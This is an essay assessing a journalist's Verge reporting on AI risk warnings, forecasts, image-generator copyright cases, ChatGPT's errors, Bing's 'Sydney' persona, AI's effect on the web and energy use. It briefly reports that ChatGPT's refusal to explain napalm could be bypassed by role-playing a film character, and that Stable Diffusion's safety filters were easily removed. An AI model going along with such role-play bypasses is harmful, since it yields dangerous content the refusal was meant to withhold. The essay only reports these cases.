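Keeping a model closed therefore gains a company some months, roughly as Howard expected for GPT-2. For someone who fears misuse, that is a reason to use those months well or to discourage open releases altogether. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes a post in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

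### The warnings of 2023

Two weeks after the Sutskever interview, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Vincent's *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* (2023), a short report published the same day, quoted the letter at length and named nine signatories, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, but included no critics. Vincent warned readers that some names on the list, including Altman's, were reportedly jokes.

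That day, WGBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) quoted a critic, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann, who liked the idea of a pause but found the letter vague and Musk's signature hypocritical, given how Tesla had resisted accountability for its self-driving software. WGBH also pointed out that another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran a company that competed with OpenAI, which Vincent didn't mention when he listed Mostaque. But Vincent did predict that the letter was unlikely to change how companies behaved but might draw in legislators, and the leading laboratories did carry on.

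Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's risks. Deputy editor Thomas Ricker, not Vincent, wrote The Verge's news story, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears* (2023), which drew mainly on Hinton's interview with The New York Times. In the story, Hinton worries first about fake images and text, and later about jobs and possibly the survival of humanity.

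Vincent returned to the subject on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement.

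Vincent's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) gave sceptics more room than his report on the pause letter had, but did not name them. It quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, several times, always from The New York Times. The sceptics got one paragraph, in which they asked how AI could soon match people at everything else if it still could not drive a car after years of work and billions of dollars. Vincent also noted that Yann LeCun had not signed, but did not ask him why. By contrast, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* (2023) focused on critics who pointed to present harms such as exploited labour and stolen data.

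The driving argument was a poor choice to represent the sceptics. Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020, although only in a limited area. The argument also assumes that a machine will master driving before it masters intellectual work. But a program can write software or prove theorems without being able to steer a car, and most scenarios in which AI gets out of control depend on intellectual ability. A named researcher would probably have given Vincent a stronger objection.

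### Forecasts of human-level AI

Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. Such views were common in November 2018, when Vincent reported in The Verge on a survey by the writer Martin Ford. Ford had interviewed 23 prominent people in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, a system as broadly capable as a human. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. The earliest date was 2029, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the latest was 2200, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

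Ford called the survey "very informal" in the chapter that the publisher Packt (2018) put online. The next earliest guesses in that chapter are 2036 and 2038. Vincent qualified the average by reporting that earlier surveys had come out closer to 30 years, and that Ford's interviewees disagreed about whether existing methods could produce human-level AI. But he also summed up the result by saying that such AI was "a comfortable distance away".

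This article treated existential risk more fairly than any other Vincent wrote in the four years before the 2023 warnings or in his reports on them, partly because Ford's interviews supplied both sides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that a machine would very competently pursue "an objective that differs from what we really want", not that it would hate people. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, argued that such scenarios distracted from ethical problems with systems already in use. Vincent reported that most interviewees thought the existential threat was extremely distant.

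The newest forecasts give much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect that by the end of 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose its human researchers than the AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ford's interviewees, on average, gave 2099 as the year when AI would have similar odds of meeting a lower standard.

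The main evidence for this is an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They are also a small group who already expected fast progress, whereas Ford deliberately interviewed people with very different views. Even so, measurements of AI speeding up research are better evidence than the guesses Ford collected, and "a comfortable distance" is no longer an accurate description of the outlook.

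Stuart Russell had told Ford that naming a date felt futile. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Russell also said that the breakthroughs AI needed had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". Less than three months after Vincent quoted him, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which was mainly a larger version of a program it had already published.

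## Image generators, ChatGPT and the costs of generative AI

On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, for anyone to download. OpenAI, by contrast, had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. Over the next 18 months Vincent wrote about what generative AI takes from people's work, how far to trust it and how much electricity it uses.

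### Stable Diffusion

In 2022, Stable Diffusion's rivals were hard to access. OpenAI's DALL-E had a waiting list and filters against violence, nudity and realistic faces, and Google did not release Imagen to the public. In *Anyone can use this AI art generator* (2022), Vincent reported that Stable Diffusion also had filters, but that anyone who downloaded it could remove them. A Reddit post explained how to do it in five seconds. Within weeks, one user had built the program into Photoshop, and others were making nude pictures of celebrities.

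Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, told Vincent that users were responsible for what they made and that bad uses would be a very small share of the total. Vincent recognized this as the industry's old claim that technology is neutral. But he didn't predict disaster, and recalled that the flood of spam people had feared from the text generator GPT-3 had not arrived. That was fair on the evidence of the time, but less reassuring for pictures, because a single fake nude can hurt the person in it.

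Mostaque also said that Stability AI had removed sexual images of children from its training data. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, the collection of over five billion captioned pictures that supplied the core of that data. The finding doesn't show how many remained after Stability AI's filtering. The researchers could examine the collection only because LAION, the German non-profit behind it, had made it public.

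LAION-5B was also full of copyrighted work. Vincent cited an analysis of 12 million of its pictures. Nearly half came from 100 websites, including Pinterest, the largest source, and stock photo sites such as Getty Images. Stable Diffusion sometimes added Getty's watermark to the pictures it generated. Mostaque answered that scraping copyrighted material from the web was legal in both the United States and Britain. This was doubtful in Britain, where the copyright exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research.

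### The copyright cases

Getty began legal proceedings against Stability AI in London in January 2023, as Vincent reported in *Getty Images Is Suing the Creators of AI Art Tool Stable Diffusion* (2023). Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told him Getty wanted neither damages nor a ban. Peters compared Stability AI to Napster, which let people share music illegally, and said he wanted something like Spotify, which negotiates with the music's owners. Getty had already sold licences to other companies for AI training.

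Getty filed a second suit in Delaware on 3 February, over more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Getty Images Sues Stability AI Over Art Generator IP Violations* (2023). A group of artists had also sued in San Francisco. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence companies are accused of violating copyrights for artwork and photos* quotes their description of Stable Diffusion as "a complex collage tool".

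Training an image generator involves copying pictures, which normally requires the owner's permission, but American law makes an exception for fair use. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) lists the four factors a court weighs: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. The purpose counts in a developer's favour if the use is "transformative", meaning it makes something new instead of replacing the original.

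By July 2026 American district judges had ruled on fair use in AI training three times without a full trial. One judge rejected the defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June 2025 two judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training language models on them. Both decisions had limits. The Anthropic judge did not excuse the company for keeping a library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The Meta judge said the authors suing the company had argued their case badly.

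He thought they might have won by arguing "market dilution", the idea that a model can harm authors by filling the market with cheap competing books, even if it doesn't reproduce a line of theirs. Both Californian judges rejected the argument that losing fees for training licences counts as harm, which makes the Spotify-like arrangement Getty hopes for less likely. Neither decision binds other courts, and according to Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, rights holders have brought more than 50 such cases in the United States.

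Getty dropped its main claim about training during the London trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the rest of the copyright case, finding that Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures it was trained on, though Getty won a narrow point about its watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win there would not settle whether training in Britain is legal.

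In the artists' case, an American judge had been more open to the idea that a model contains copies. He dismissed most of the claims in October 2023, but in August 2024 he found it plausible that Stable Diffusion holds "compressed copies" of its training pictures, according to the blog post *Courts Split on AI Training Rights*. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he did not need proof, whereas the High Court had heard evidence at a trial. If a model does contain copies, every download of it may be an infringement.

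AI output can also infringe copyright, whatever courts decide about training. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be liable for replies from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright. Vincent wrote in January 2023 that legal experts were divided and that the courts would have to decide, but nearly four years later the courts have settled only parts of the question.

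### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *OpenAI’s new chatbot can explain code and write sitcom scripts*, Vincent called it a huge improvement on earlier chatbots but warned that it often presented invented information as fact. ChatGPT could find a bug in a program and explain it in the voice of a pirate. When the biologist Carl Bergstrom asked for a Wikipedia entry about himself, it wrote one with several false details. It refused to explain how to make napalm, but people could get round the refusal by asking it to play a character in a film.

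Some users were already announcing the end of Google. Vincent thought a chatbot would beat a search engine if it could present information accurately, but he saw accuracy as the problem. He relied mostly on examples other people had posted, and he declined to judge a disputed piece of code because he was not a programmer.

Days later, Vincent reported that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers after users posted thousands of them. In *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), he quoted the moderators' explanation that the answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". Users could generate an answer in seconds, but a volunteer with some expertise had to read it closely to find the mistake.

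The volume of bad ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow was a real example of what Jeremy Howard had worried about when OpenAI announced GPT-2. It also counts against an argument by Yann LeCun, which Vincent reported in the same article, that language models don't make bad text any easier to share. Bad answers had always been easy to share on Stack Overflow, but until ChatGPT, the work of writing them had limited their number.

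The moderators gave no error rate, and Vincent wrote that the huge scale of such systems made it impossible to say what percentage of their output was false. Despite that scale, programmers could have checked a random sample of a few hundred of the answers to get a decent estimate, at least for Stack Overflow.

### "Vast autocomplete systems"

Vincent attributed these errors to how the programs work. In a passage that The Verge was still quoting on its AI page in 2025, he called them "vast autocomplete systems" with no hard-coded database of facts. Training adjusts a language model until it assigns a high probability to the word that actually comes next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true, so it can produce a false biography as easily as a correct one.

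*They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, a review of two books on AI, traces the underlying idea to 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon tested his wife, Betty, to show how much people know about the statistics of their language without realizing it.

Describing chatbots as autocomplete correctly leads people to expect fluent mistakes, and it also fits some odder failures. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how researchers at Apple took an arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way, as one would expect if the models were partly matching familiar patterns.

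But calling ChatGPT "autocomplete" leaves out a stage of training that Vincent himself had reported. Human trainers ranked its early replies, and OpenAI tuned the program towards the kind they preferred, so it no longer simply predicted how text on the web would continue. The word also suggests a low limit on the program's abilities, which doesn't follow from the method. A program that reliably predicts the next line of a correct proof must somehow keep track of the argument, even if it writes one word at a time.

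Language models have turned out to be capable of very difficult work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Vincent's warning still applies in part, because predicting words does not check whether they are true. Lean checked this proof, but there is usually no such checker for a biography or a medical question.

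### The AI mirror test

In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users of its search engine, Bing, a chatbot that at times called itself Sydney and talked about its feelings. In *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*, Vincent (2023) compared people's reactions to the chatbot with an experiment that tests whether an animal recognizes itself in a mirror. He argued that people were mistaking a reflection of human writing for another being.

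Vincent's best argument was that Bing's speeches about wanting to be alive were very weak evidence that it wanted anything. Its training text included many stories about intelligent machines that want to be free, and a program trained to continue such text will produce these speeches whether or not it wants anything. Microsoft also said that Bing tended to reflect the tone of the person using it. Vincent cited Anthropic research that found larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back.

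People had made the same mistake with much simpler software. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, had only a few stock phrases, yet its designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked by how quickly it produced "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Vincent thought the illusion was harmful because it gave chatbots undeserved authority over people's emotions and beliefs. That same week, users of the companion app Replika were mourning after the company removed the app's erotic role play.

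Vincent was a little unfair to his two main examples, Kevin Roose of The New York Times and the newsletter writer Ben Thompson. Both had written plainly that Sydney was not sentient. Vincent based his case on their tone, including Thompson's use of "she" and a Times headline about the bot revealing its feelings. Roose's foreboding that AI had crossed a threshold was partly a prediction about the technology's effect on the world, and that prediction looks better now than it did then.

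Vincent also went further than his argument allowed when he wrote that we know "for certain" that language models are not sentient. If Bing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, then the talk is not evidence either way. To be certain, Vincent would have needed an account of what sentience requires and a reason to think that no language model could meet those requirements. His only reason was that the software predicts text, and it is disputed whether that rules out a mind.

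The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a fuller case for the same comparison in Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror*. She argues that AI differs from a mind in structure and function, just as a reflection lacks the warmth and depth of a face. The analogy describes her view clearly, though someone who suspects that models have minds would deny that they are like mirrors.

*The Mirror Test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the test to the machines. A model may notice that a user has pasted its earlier words back to it, which requires comparing the content and not just checking who sent the message. The post treats this as self-recognition and makes no claim about consciousness. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a model can do, but it doesn't settle whether the model is conscious either. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, and few people think they feel anything.

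### What AI does to the web

By June 2023 Vincent was more worried about chatbots' sources than about their personalities. In *AI is killing the old web* (2023), he argued that websites had grown large by getting masses of people to fill them with writing and pictures. Generative AI can now fill them far more cheaply, but only because companies trained it on those people's work. Its output then competes with them for readers. If the sources lose readers and income, fewer people will produce new work or correct the machines' errors. Google might even run out of human writing to summarize.

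The errors matter to this argument because they are hard to see. As a test, Vincent showed Chris, a moderator of Reddit's hiking forum, a report on waterproof shoes written by a program called AutoGPT. Chris said it was filler with factual errors, and that following AI's advice would probably lead to "hurt feet on the trail". The test was sensible reporting, but one report and one judge can't show how AI compares with the many poor shoe guides that people write. Vincent admitted that people spread plenty of misinformation too.

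Vincent also noticed that companies could use AI as an excuse. Reddit blamed scraping by AI firms when it raised the price of access to its data, but it was preparing to sell shares and wanted more revenue anyway. He acknowledged that a web full of junk might push readers to pay for sources they trusted.

Evidence from search supports him on the loss of readers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it didn't. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, people clicked on a source inside the summary in only about 1% of visits.

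Websites now publish a lot of AI writing, but so far it has not displaced human writing in search results. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles on the web, but only 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's results. Both estimates rely on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes, but the gap between them is large.

Vincent wrote that the management of Stack Overflow, one of his main examples, had "essentially reversed" its ban on generative AI by demanding more evidence before moderators could remove a post. But Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still forbade all use of generative AI in posts that July, even to reword an answer. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes how the site's parent network has since tested AI answers that stay hidden until users have checked and edited them.

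*Unraveling the Impact*, a study of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers, found that answers received more upvotes after the ban, but that users posted less and fewer newcomers contributed. Vincent had concentrated on bad answers crowding out good ones, but a site can also decline because its users take their questions to a chatbot. According to The Verge's *Stack Overflow users don't trust AI. They're using it anyway*, the company expanded its business of selling the community's data to AI firms, so it now earns money from firms whose products compete with it.

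### Electricity

In his last article for The Verge, Vincent asked how much electricity generative AI uses. Nobody outside the companies knew. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that developers used to publish what hardware they trained a model on and for how long, but had stopped as AI became profitable. She said outsiders could not tell what ChatGPT was made of.

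Vincent cited an estimate that training GPT-3 used just under 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 130 American homes use in a year. At 0.8 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for an hour of Netflix, that equals 1,625,000 hours of viewing, or about 185 years. Estimates for streaming differ by a factor of ten or more, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale. A company trains a model once but may then run it billions of times.

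Running a trained model is called inference. Luccioni and her colleagues had measured it for 88 models, repeating each task 1,000 times:

| Task, repeated 1,000 times | Average electricity | Netflix equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying text | 0.002 kWh | 9 seconds |
| Generating text | 0.047 kWh | 3.5 minutes |
| Generating images | 2.907 kWh | 3.6 hours |

An image therefore took about 60 times as much electricity as a piece of text. Vincent wrote that generating one "can use almost as much energy as charging your smartphone", which he put at 0.012 kWh. That fits only the least efficient image generator in the study, which used 11.49 kWh per 1,000 images, or 96% of a charge each. The average in the table, 2.907 kWh per 1,000 images, works out to about a quarter of a charge each. Vincent stressed the word "can" and explained that the ten generators varied hugely, but he put the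 average beside the smartphone comparison without giving the figure for the least efficient generator.

Alex de Vries, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, had tried to estimate the AI industry's total electricity use. Nvidia sold about 95% of AI hardware, so he started from the number of servers it was likely to ship. If 1.5 million of them ran at full power all year, each drawing between 6.5 and 10.2 kilowatts, they would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours. He projected that AI could reach this level by 2027 and told Vincent it might amount to half a percent of the world's electricity use, a share that matches the top of his range.

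The projection now looks too low. In 2025 de Vries estimated that AI hardware could be drawing 23 gigawatts by the end of that year. Over a full year, that would be about 200 TWh, 50% more than his upper figure for 2027. The estimate is still based on hardware sales rather than meter readings, and machines that sit idle part of the time would use less.

Vincent also cited the International Energy Agency's forecasts for all data centres, which do far more than run AI. The agency estimated that they used 460 TWh of electricity in 2022 and expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. It later put their 2025 use at about 485 TWh, so reaching even the bottom of that range would have required an increase of more than a quarter in one year. The older figures also included cryptocurrency, which explains part of the gap. De Vries had warned Vincent that more efficient hardware might not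 reduce AI's consumption, because companies would use the savings to build bigger models.
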